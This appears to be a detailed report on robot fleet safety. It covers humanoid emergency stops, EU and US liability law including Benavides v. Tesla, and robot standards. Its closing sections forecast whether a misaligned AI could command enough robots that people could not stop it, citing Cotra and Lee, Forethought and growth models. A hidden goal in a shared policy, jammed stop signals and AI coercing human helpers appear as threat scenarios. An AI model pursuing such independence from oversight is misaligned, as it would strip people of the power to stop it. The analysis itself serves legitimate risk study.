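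The robot is guaranteed to keep its distance only if the sensors measure d correctly and the motors can respond in time. If a cloth covers the hand, the filter may have no distance measurement and let the dangerous command through. The filter also can't prevent hazards that engineers haven't expressed as a value of h. Zhu and colleagues point out that a robot can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water.

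Reviewers such as the one in LEASH cover some of these missing hazards, but they also rely on camera images and can make errors that a distance calculation can't. If every robot in a fleet uses the same reviewer, a mistake about one kind of object becomes another common-cause failure.

### Why a humanoid can't simply stop

All these protections depend on the robot having a safe way to stop. The simplest emergency stop, Category 0, cuts power to the motors immediately. A Category 1 stop first brings the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power.

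A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually do either, because its brakes hold it in place. A walking humanoid not only needs power to stay upright but may also need another step before it can stand still. In a simple model, it has to place its foot a distance

x = v√(z / g)

ahead of its centre of mass. Here v is its forward speed, z the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre a second, with the centre of mass 0.9 metres up, x is about 0.3 metres. If somebody cuts the power before that foot lands, the robot will probably fall, and a robot 1.75 metres tall can hit a person standing well over a metre away.

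A humanoid therefore generally needs a Category 1 stop, which gives it time to finish the step. But this stop depends on the robot's joints, sensors and balance software, and the emergency may be a fault in one of them. Cutting power immediately avoids that dependence but makes the robot fall. Wheels or a wide, heavy base would remove most of the problem, but the robot could no longer reach some of the places a walking robot can.

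The American company Agility Robotics said in 2025 that it had added a Category 1 stop to its warehouse humanoid, Digit. Its next model, Digit 5, is due to ship in 2027 and will work outside a safety cage. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes Agility's partnership with FORT Robotics to supplement Digit's own detection of people. A worker will be able to stop a robot with a hand-held pendant, and other equipment will give the robot information that its own sensors don't provide.

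A pendant is useful when someone sees a problem developing, but it is too slow for a sudden one. If the worker takes a second to notice and press the button, a robot walking at 1 metre a second covers a metre before it begins to stop. Sensors on the walls or ceiling could help more, because they might detect a person the robot can't see behind a shelf.

Both additions depend on a connection, so they need the same protection as the rest of the fleet's network. Safety designers usually make a robot stop if it loses the signal. This is sensible for one robot, but in a fleet an intruder who jams the signal could stop hundreds at once. Before relying on such a system, a warehouse could interrupt the signal at random points in the robot's stride, with and without a load, and record how far the robot travels and how often it falls.

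## Laws, standards and court rulings on who answers for harm

A logistics company in Germany leases a wheeled robot with one arm. The leasing firm runs the fleet and installs updates, a second firm builds the robots, and a third supplies the policy that controls them. One night the robot receives an updated policy, trained partly on records from other customers' warehouses, where nobody walks between the shelves. The next morning its arm swings faster than before and breaks a worker's wrist.

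The case is invented, but each firm in it has a real counterpart, and the worker could have a claim against several of them.

### One injury, several claims

An injured worker's first payment will probably come from insurance, whoever was to blame. German employers pay into a statutory accident scheme that covers treatment and part of lost wages, and most American employers must carry similar workers' compensation insurance. In exchange, workers generally can't sue their employer unless the employer meant to hurt them, though some American states allow other exceptions. Neither system normally pays for pain and suffering, so the worker has a reason to sue someone other than the employer. In 1979, a parts-retrieval robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan. His family sued the robot's maker, Litton, and a jury awarded them $10 million in 1983.

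A negligence claim against the leasing firm would have to show that it owed the worker a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. American judges sometimes express reasonable care as an inequality from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < PL,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm it would have removed and L the size of the loss. Say an untested update gives each robot a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a €500,000 injury, and a trial costing €60,000 would remove 80% of that risk. Across 2,000 robots the trial saves €80,000 on average, so skipping it is careless. Across 200 robots it saves only €8,000, and a firm could reasonably skip it. A fault standard therefore demands more testing from larger fleets, but a worker hurt by a small fleet may get nothing from the firm.

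Product liability, the usual claim against a maker, requires a defect rather than carelessness. American law generally recognises three kinds of defect: an item that departs from its intended design, a design for which a safer, reasonable alternative existed, and a missing warning. The broken wrist best fits the second kind, because every robot received the policy its developers intended to send. The worker could also sue the model supplier as the maker of a defective component.

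The firms then settle among themselves who bears the cost, a process lawyers call recourse. If a worker's loss is €200,000 and the accident insurer has paid €120,000 of it, the insurer can usually reclaim that sum from the maker, and the worker can claim the other €80,000 from it. The maker can then claim against the model supplier, which owes it €140,000 if their contract makes the supplier responsible for 70% of the loss.

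Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* points out that training an AI system on a company's own data could count as remodelling the product, which can make the company liable as its manufacturer. A logistics company that fine-tunes a leased robot without the manufacturer's consent could therefore take on much more legal risk than one that leaves the robot unchanged.

### Updates and learned behaviour under the EU directive

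The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes claims against the maker and the model supplier considerably easier. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server. The model supplier counts as a manufacturer even if it had no part in building the robot. Information is not a product, so the other customers probably wouldn't be liable just because their records were used to train the model.

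The 1985 law that the directive replaces let a maker avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fits the wrist case well because the robot was safe until the update. The new directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control, and a maker has control if it can still send updates.

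Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour, so it cannot defend itself by arguing that a robot learned the behaviour by itself.

A maker can still avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was in its control. For a fleet that receives updates, this period can last for years after sale. The defence looks weak in the wrist case, because a trial with a dummy arm beside the shelf would have revealed the faster swing. It might be stronger for a movement that a policy makes once in ten million attempts.

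The worker normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the evidence is on the firms' servers. A worker who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the firms to disclose it. Useful records would include the training data, the tests on the update and any near misses at other sites. Fleets can supply unusually good evidence, because an expert could run the old and new policies on the same camera images and compare the movements.

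The court must presume that the robot was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the worker only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions.

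One successful claim could help other victims of the same fault. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a device can count as defective if others in its series have a potential defect. The directive's preamble extends this reasoning to products generally. Robots running the same version of a policy closely resemble a production series, but no court appears to have decided whether they are one.

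The directive also covers some of the failures that security researchers have demonstrated. If an intruder uses a security flaw to steer a robot into somebody, the intruder's role doesn't reduce the maker's liability for the flaw. A robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its internet connection may also be defective. A recall is relevant evidence but doesn't create a presumption of a defect, and a better update doesn't by itself prove that the previous version was defective. Without these two rules, a company would have a reason to delay repairs.

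An injured person may claim the full loss from any liable firm, and no contract can remove that right. However, a robot maker may agree in advance not to recover any of that compensation from a small software company. In the wrist case, such an agreement would leave the maker to pay the whole €200,000. The directive doesn't cover the warehouse's broken shelves, because it compensates only individuals and excludes property used purely for business.

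### Which robots and countries the directive covers

The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the directive apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, instead of after December 9. A robot delivered in November 2026 therefore remains under the old law, even if an identical one delivered after December 8 falls under the new law. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years.

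An update can bring an older robot under the new rules only if it is a "substantial modification". Where product-safety law sets no other threshold, the directive requires the update to change the robot's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker didn't foresee in its first risk assessment. The update must also create a new hazard, change the nature of a hazard or increase the risk. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that any update might bring an older robot under the new rules, which goes further than the directive's definition.

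A company that describes regular fleet retraining in its first risk assessment could argue that every later update was foreseen. An injured worker could reply that the company foresaw retraining in general but not an arm that swings faster near people. Courts will have to decide how specific the foresight must be. The maker of a robot sold under the new law remains liable for its updates either way, but a substantial modification restarts the ten-year limit on claims.

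Many countries were late in writing the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its act on October 27. Ireland's government had promised to meet the December 9 deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on December 4 that the government still hadn't published a draft. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

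National versions of the directive also differ. The directive lets countries deny makers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so. Finland and Sweden have also drafted easier conditions for presuming a defect in complex cases, though it is less clear that the directive allows this.

Germany's act gives courts more power to obtain evidence than the directive does. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), a court can order disclosure from firms that aren't parties to the case, such as suppliers and software providers. In the wrist case, the worker could sue only the robot maker and still obtain records from the model supplier. An expert can examine source code or training data without the other side seeing them, at least at first. If an outside firm refuses to disclose, it may face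 penalties, but the court won't presume a defect.

Industry and consumer groups disagreed about the German bill at a hearing described in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). A representative of the chambers of commerce warned that weak protection for trade secrets could raise prices and harm innovation. The federation of consumer organisations wanted a right to evidence before a lawsuit begins. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for this right, because a company that expects a court to order disclosure has a reason to show its evidence early and deter a hopeless claim.

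### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The directive applies after somebody is hurt, whereas the EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 20, 2027, sets safety requirements that a robot must meet before it goes on sale. A system that learns and performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the arm, needs an independent assessment. But if separate equipment protects people, a policy that only controls how the robot moves boxes may not count as a safety function, so the robot's maker can often do the assessment itself.

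The AI Act was going to add its own high-risk duties for AI safety components in machinery, covering matters such as training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. In 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus exempted machinery from these duties. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* reports that the European Commission has until August 2028 to move AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Until then, machinery makers face no equivalent binding AI duties.

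The Machinery Regulation already requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and movement space, and their safety software to record data about its decisions. The article's claim that the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is therefore slightly overstated. The regulation has much less on how a company selects and checks training data, where the fault in the wrist case began.

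The EU AI Act's high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone AI systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products other than machinery. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) still lists machinery under the 2028 date, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) confirms that machinery has a separate carve-out. It attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and to countries that were slow to appoint the bodies responsible for checks. Warehouse software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour could still fall under the 2027 duties, because the Act treats some employment systems as high-risk.

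If the robot in the wrist case lacked the decision records that the Machinery Regulation requires, the court could presume that it was defective. A breach of a safety rule thus makes compensation easier to win, even if no inspector noticed it before the accident. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). National law therefore still governs negligence claims over AI.

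### Driving law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how an approved car drives itself. The government must write safety principles that require such cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than requiring them to match the average driver, because that average includes people who drive drunk or tired. An earlier law, from 2018, makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim doesn't have to examine the software. The insurer can then pursue whoever was responsible. In 2025 the government said it would implement the full system in the second half of 2027, and brought small commercial pilots forward to spring 2026.

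In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle design, while states regulate driving and most compensation claims. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and need federal approval before selling them only if they want an exemption from a safety standard. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before the House of Representatives in early 2026, would have raised the annual limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 per maker and required companies to prepare a documented argument that their driving systems are safe.

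California requires companies to have a permit to operate driverless cars. Rules of April 28, 2026 let its Department of Motor Vehicles restrict part of a company's service, for example by place, speed, weather or number of cars, instead of suspending all of it. The freeway ban on Waymo is one such restriction. Police can also send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. The notice carries no automatic fine, but it gives the department a record of repeated violations.

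Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. A qualified person must supervise them remotely and be able to switch them off. The vehicle's keeper, usually the fleet company, must compensate victims even if nobody was careless, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident.

| Place and machine | Who answers for harm | Legal test | Power to stop a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
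| EU, warehouse robots | Manufacturer and component makers | A defect, without proof of fault | National authorities can restrict sales or order a recall |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | Keeper, and the manufacturer if there is a defect | Keeper liable without fault, up to a cap | Authorities can suspend or withdraw approval |
| UK, self-driving cars under the 2024 Act | Insurer first, then whoever was responsible | The car caused the accident while driving itself | Government can suspend or withdraw authorisation |
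| California, driverless cars | Operator and manufacturer | Negligence or a defect | State can suspend a permit or restrict part of the service |
| US federal law, all vehicles | Manufacturer, for recalls | A safety defect or breach of a standard | NHTSA can order a recall |

### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest American verdict in this area concerns a car with a driver. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019, using the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and struck a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

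A federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable in August 2025. It judged McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which only Tesla has to pay. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that $19.5 million of the $42.6 million goes to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. McGee had already settled with both. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

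Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find both that there was a defect and that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The court had not announced a decision when Tesla made its filing in November 2026.

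The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict against Tesla, or at least cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The cap, applied to Tesla's share, would cut the total from about $243 million to about $170 million.

The verdict shows that a jury may blame a carmaker even when the driver was plainly careless. It doesn't settle who pays when nobody is driving. Without McGee, no driver would have borne 67% of the blame, but the victims would still have had to prove a defect or negligence by the company. The case also shows why access to evidence matters. Tesla said it couldn't find important crash data, which an expert hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered from the car's computer.

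Cases about self-driving cars have often ended in settlements, which create no precedent. In 2018 Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, sued General Motors after a collision with a Cruise test car, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. GM accepted in its reply that the car had to use reasonable care, but they settled within months. Uber settled with the family of Elaine Herzberg soon after one of its test cars killed her in Arizona that year. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the employee at the wheel later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to a pedestrian dragged by one of its taxis.

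No court appears to have ruled on an injury that it traced to a policy trained on a fleet's pooled experience. Such a ruling would have to address whether a company can defend a dangerous movement by citing the policy's good average record.

### Robot safety standards

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO revised both parts in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker supplies it, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the space around it. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, including limits on contact force, and added cybersecurity requirements.

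Following a standard is usually voluntary. In the EU, if the Commission formally lists a standard under a safety law, a machine that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In a negligence case, compliance with a standard is evidence of care but seldom a complete defence.

ISO 10218 relies heavily on assessing the risks of each installation. If a warehouse replaces a rubber gripper with a blade, somebody clearly has to repeat that assessment. Retraining the robot's control policy can change the risk just as much without a visible change, so a company needs its own rule for deciding when an update is large enough to require a new assessment.

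The standard also fits poorly with robots that must keep moving to stay upright. A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, which was a working draft in 2025, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that actively balance on legs or wheels. Until ISO publishes it, makers of walking humanoids have no finished standard specifically for these robots that defines a safe stop, and have to justify their designs case by case.

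### Strict liability or fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The EU directive is a partial version because the victim still has to show a defect, which Germany's rule for vehicle keepers doesn't require.

Germany extended that approach to electric scooter fleets in July 2026, when its parliament made rental companies pay for accidents if the victim can't get compensation from the person who caused them, according to dpa-AFX's *Strengere Haftungsregeln bei E-Scooter-Unfällen*. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, argued that companies that earn money from the scooters should also answer for the damage. Her argument applies even more strongly to a robot fleet, whose operator controls the machines' behaviour as well as renting them out.

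The main argument for strict liability is that a fleet company can test the policy, read the logs and change every machine overnight, while an injured worker can do none of this. The company can also spread the cost of injuries across its fleet. If 2,000 robots cause one €500,000 injury a year, insurance against it costs about €250 per robot a year before the insurer's expenses. Because the company must pay even for accidents it couldn't have prevented at a reasonable cost, it has a reason to consider whether each extra robot is worth the risk.

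Defenders of a fault standard reply that strict liability can discourage safer machines. In much of the United States, a human driver who injures somebody without being careless often owes nothing. If the company responsible for a driverless car had to pay in the same situation, the car could cost more to insure per accident than a human driver while having fewer accidents. Business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a related argument about *Benavides*, warning that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer designs (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have an obvious interest in the outcome.

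The objection about driverless cars is fair, but it depends on the law treating human drivers and machines differently. Germany largely avoids this by making the keeper of an ordinary car liable without fault too. If driverless cars cause far fewer injuries, their operators should also have fewer claims to pay. Punitive damages punish misconduct instead of covering a loss, so a country could adopt strict liability without them.

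Strict liability for ordinary losses seems the better rule for robots, particularly when a company keeps changing the robot's policy after delivery. The fault test is still useful when one firm seeks recourse against another, because both sides have experts who can argue about whose carelessness introduced the error.

### Approval before release or recall afterwards

The strongest case for prior approval is that compensation can't undo an injury. Social Europe describes a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. The worker had no say in whether to trust the brake and couldn't check it. Waiting for an accident is worse when machines share a fault, because hundreds may have it before the first accident reveals it. Waymo's cars were still entering closed freeway lanes months after the first recall for that problem, which suggests that recalls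 don't always lead to a lasting fix.

Supporters of recalls argue that approval would miss many of the same faults. The school-bus error, for example, was rare enough that a small trial could have missed it. Approval also delays safety fixes, and the delays may grow if an inspector must pass every update. A company that waits months for approval may combine many changes in one release, which makes it harder to find the one that caused a problem.

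A rough calculation shows when a review is worth the delay. Let p be the chance that an update contains a serious fault, q the chance that a reviewer catches it, and H the number of injuries the fault would otherwise cause. Let b be the number of injuries a good update prevents each month, and d the delay in months. A review reduces injuries if

qpH > bd,

ignoring the small chance that the delayed update would have been faulty anyway.

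At their recent mileage and crash rate, Waymo's cars have roughly 33 injury crashes a quarter. An update that prevented a fifth of them would prevent nearly seven a quarter. If 5% of updates have a serious fault and reviewers catch half of those, delaying this update for a three-month review would prevent more injury crashes than it allows only if a typical fault would cause more than about 270, which seems implausible. For a one-week review, the threshold is about 21. If an update only makes the cars faster or adds a feature, delaying it causes no injuries.

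The percentages are invented, but they give a reason for treating each kind of change differently. A new type of robot, or driving in a new kind of place, justifies approval in advance, because there is little experience with it and the public can wait. Major updates justify a short review followed by a staged release. An urgent repair should go out quickly, with a duty to report what it changed and a regulator that can restrict the fleet the same day. The update that broke the worker's wrist was not urgent, so delaying it for a week's trial in a warehouse with people in it would have done very little harm.

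## Arguments and forecasts about very large robot fleets

Nobody has run a fleet of a billion general-purpose robots, so claims about what one could do rest on argument and projection.

The main worry is that a very large robot fleet would remove a check on AI. Today, AI systems still need people for nearly all physical work, such as mining metals, running power stations and replacing failed parts. Those people can refuse to help if somebody misuses a system, or if a system is misaligned and pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

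### The argument from physical independence

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, debate when AI could survive without people. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems that, with their factories, mines and robots, could keep growing in number if every human died. She thinks an AI would probably need to be self-sufficient before it could deliberately drive humanity extinct, presumably because it would otherwise lose its power supply.

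The argument has three premises:

- Robots can do nearly all the physical work that AI depends on.
- One AI system, or several acting together, can command enough of those robots.
- People can't switch the robots off, starve them of power and parts, or otherwise stop them.

Even if all three held, the AI would still need a reason to act against people. A premise of the argument is that misuse or misalignment gives the AI one.

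### Are robots capable enough?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an international group of experts, lists useful robot work, such as housework, among the tasks that most experts agree general-purpose AI cannot do. According to the report, the best vision-language-action models can follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled place, though they still perform poorly with unusual shapes and unexpected events.

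That assessment quickly became outdated. In October, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) described tests of OpenAI's general-purpose model on eight physical robots, from single arms to a humanoid. The model had not been trained on any of them. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, but folded cloth in only two of four trials on one arm and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

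The model was also extremely slow. It spent about 90% of each humanoid run deliberating, and moving one object could take over an hour. In a simulated kitchen that kept running while the model deliberated, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for another 90 seconds and the egg charred. A person could easily walk up to a robot this slow and switch it off.

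GPT-6 Astra performs better when paired with a faster policy, in this case a vision-language-action model. On a set of simulated tasks, the vision-language-action model alone succeeded 7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra alone 16%. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed the movements the faster model proposed, four at a time, success rose to 26%. Giving it demonstrations beforehand and having it review two movements at a time raised success to 54%. Progress could therefore be rapid, but the best result still depended on demonstrations of the tasks.

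### Could one system control enough of them?

No operator today has a fleet that could keep an AI system running. Even at Amazon, most robots can do little besides move shelves or packages. An intruder could take control of many robots without owning them, as the flaw in DJI's robot vacuums showed, but those vacuums couldn't have maintained the power stations an AI system needs.

Common control could also arise if many robot makers licensed the same model. Robots with different owners would then run the same policy, and a hidden fault or goal in it could affect all of them, even though no single operator could command them all. This risk would not show up in a count of the robots each company owns.

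### Could people stop them?

People could easily stop today's AI systems because those systems depend on so many workers. Cotra guesses that sustaining them takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Nobody seems to have counted these workers properly.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how small the human workforce could get before robots do everything. Cotra imagines millions of robots assisted by a few thousand people, who would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee thinks a modern economy would need far more people, because the remaining tasks are scattered across mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces, and a worker in Taiwan can't free a jammed machine at a mine in Chile.

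The number of people AI needs matters well before it reaches zero. Cotra points out that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it might find enough willing helpers or coerce enough people into helping. People may also become unwilling to stop robots while they still can. For example, a hospital that relies on robots to move patients would hesitate to turn them all off, even if it had good reason to suspect a fault.

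Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years. Much of the gap comes from their different views of what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is mainly their "brains", which are improving fast, while Lee also emphasises hands, energy use and the cost of repairs. The tests of GPT-6 Astra give some support to both views, since slow decisions spoiled the egg and an overheating torso ended both of one robot's attempts to collect flowers.

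### The industrial explosion

A few thousand humanoids can't replace tens of millions of workers, so the argument depends heavily on how fast robots could multiply. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examine this question in *The industrial explosion* (2025). They assume that AI can already do the intellectual work of top human experts cheaply and in any quantity.

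In their account, AI first directs human workers, perhaps raising physical output tenfold. Robots then take over the physical work and build factories that make more robots. Eventually, machines far smaller than today's robots might assemble products atom by atom.

Hadshar and Davidson estimate the speed of the robot stage in two ways. American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for each dollar of physical capital it used. If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years, and they think AI could shorten this by running the equipment better. They also calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. Their simplest calculation gives five months, and several corrections lengthen this to about a year. They conclude that the number of robots might double in roughly a year at first, and eventually in weeks or days.

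Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar starting speed with more detailed data. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In simplified form, the method finds the fastest growth rate g for which

x = Ax + gBx.

Here x is the output of each industry, A is the materials and replacement parts used up per unit of output, and B is the equipment needed to make each unit. Everything the economy produces either goes back into production or becomes new equipment. Binder replaces human workers with the robots and computer chips that would do their work. With 2017 production methods, output doubles about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time.

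The build-up would start more slowly because today's economy has few autonomous robots. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again.

Some work may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold without more workers, because the people who did the other nineteen could switch to that one. This works only if they can be where the task is and know how to do it, which Lee doubts.

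### From five million robots to a billion

Going from the five million factory robots now in use to a billion robots takes

log₂(1,000,000,000 / 5,000,000) = log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 doublings.

At one doubling a year, that is under eight years. At one every five years, it is about 38.

Consumption alone could account for that difference. In an online discussion of *The industrial explosion*, Davidson acknowledged that the analysis implicitly assumes the economy reinvests all its output. Today it reinvests about 20%, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

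Robots also wear out. A simple formula for the growth rate is

g = sv − δ,

where s is the share of output reinvested, v is the number of robots that each existing robot could add in a year if nothing went to consumption, and δ is the fraction that wear out each year. The doubling time is ln 2 / g. The table sets v at 0.69, which gives one doubling a year when s is 1 and nothing wears out.

| Output reinvested | Working life of a robot | Doubling time | Five million to one billion |
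|---|---|---|---|
| All | Unlimited | 1 year | 7.6 years |
| All | 5 years | 1.4 years | 11 years |
| All | 2 years | 3.6 years | 27 years |
| Half | 10 years | 2.8 years | 21 years |
| One-fifth | Unlimited | 5 years | 38 years |
| One-fifth | 10 years | 18 years | 137 years |

If robots lasted less than about 17 months, their number would shrink even with everything reinvested. Improvements in technology would raise the growth rate. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that if robots improve as fast as the wider economy has, the growth rate might double after every three doublings of the robot stock. With an initial doubling time of one year and no wear, the billionth robot would then arrive in just under five years.

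### How fast robot numbers are growing now

The stock of factory robots grew 9% in 2025. At that rate, it would double every eight years and reach a billion in about 61 years. To double the stock within a year, factories would have to install five million robots, more than eight times as many as they installed in 2025.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated annual production for several kinds of robot.

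| Robots | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

The total number of robots is a poor measure of the danger. If production of wheeled robots keeps growing at its current rate, makers will build another billion in about ten years, but most will be vacuum cleaners. Humanoids are closer to what the argument requires, and getting from the 16,000 made in 2025 to a billion would take 16 doublings. Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month doubling time, because growth started from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

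### What could slow production

Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if demand for robots suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027. Building new factories would take six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. Precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would be in shortest supply. Existing reducer production would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any reducers.

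They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. At a constant 10 million a year, building a billion would take a century. They leave out robots building robots and assume that ordinary people manage the work, so their forecast doesn't refute Forethought's, but it suggests that the years before any such explosion would be slow.

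Mines take longer to develop than factories. One critic in the discussion of *The industrial explosion* cited averages of more than a decade for exploration and feasibility studies, then 4.4 years for planning, permits and construction. Davidson replied that mines can be built in parallel, so a three-year wait requires only that each round be eight times larger than the last. That answer is reasonable for known deposits but less so for those that still need exploration. Binder notes that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth very little.

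Energy limits how fast a robot fleet can grow more than how large it can get. A billion robots using an average of 500 watts each would need 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the electricity the world now generates. Another critic pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to produce the energy used to make it, so factories powered only by their own panels couldn't double faster than that. Better panels would allow faster doubling. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

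Permits for robot factories depend on politics, but Binder argues that refusing them would only move the factories elsewhere, because some country would accept the robots and become vastly richer. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Erdil and Besiroglu are more cautious. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

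Repair may be the most underrated limit. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If the robot worked at a tenth of a person's speed, that would take 60 weeks, before counting electricity, computing and spare parts. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week, one of Lee's examples, might never pay for itself.

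### Would slow deployment give enough warning?

Lee bases his forecast of a long timeline on how machines that already work have spread. He visited Starship's delivery robots at an American university and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He treats humanoids as an early warning and will take forecasts of short timelines more seriously if humanoid numbers rise quickly while their cost and repair needs fall.

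A very large robot fleet would be hard to build unnoticed. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, and perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 staff. This visibility is an advantage over software, which a company can copy overnight.

Outsiders who can count robot factories may still not know which model controls the robots or who can update it. A single update could also put a fleet under common control, even if the fleet was built slowly and openly for useful work. Warning would therefore require monitoring software and access as well as production, and someone would have to be willing to act on the warning.

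### Could software do grave harm sooner?

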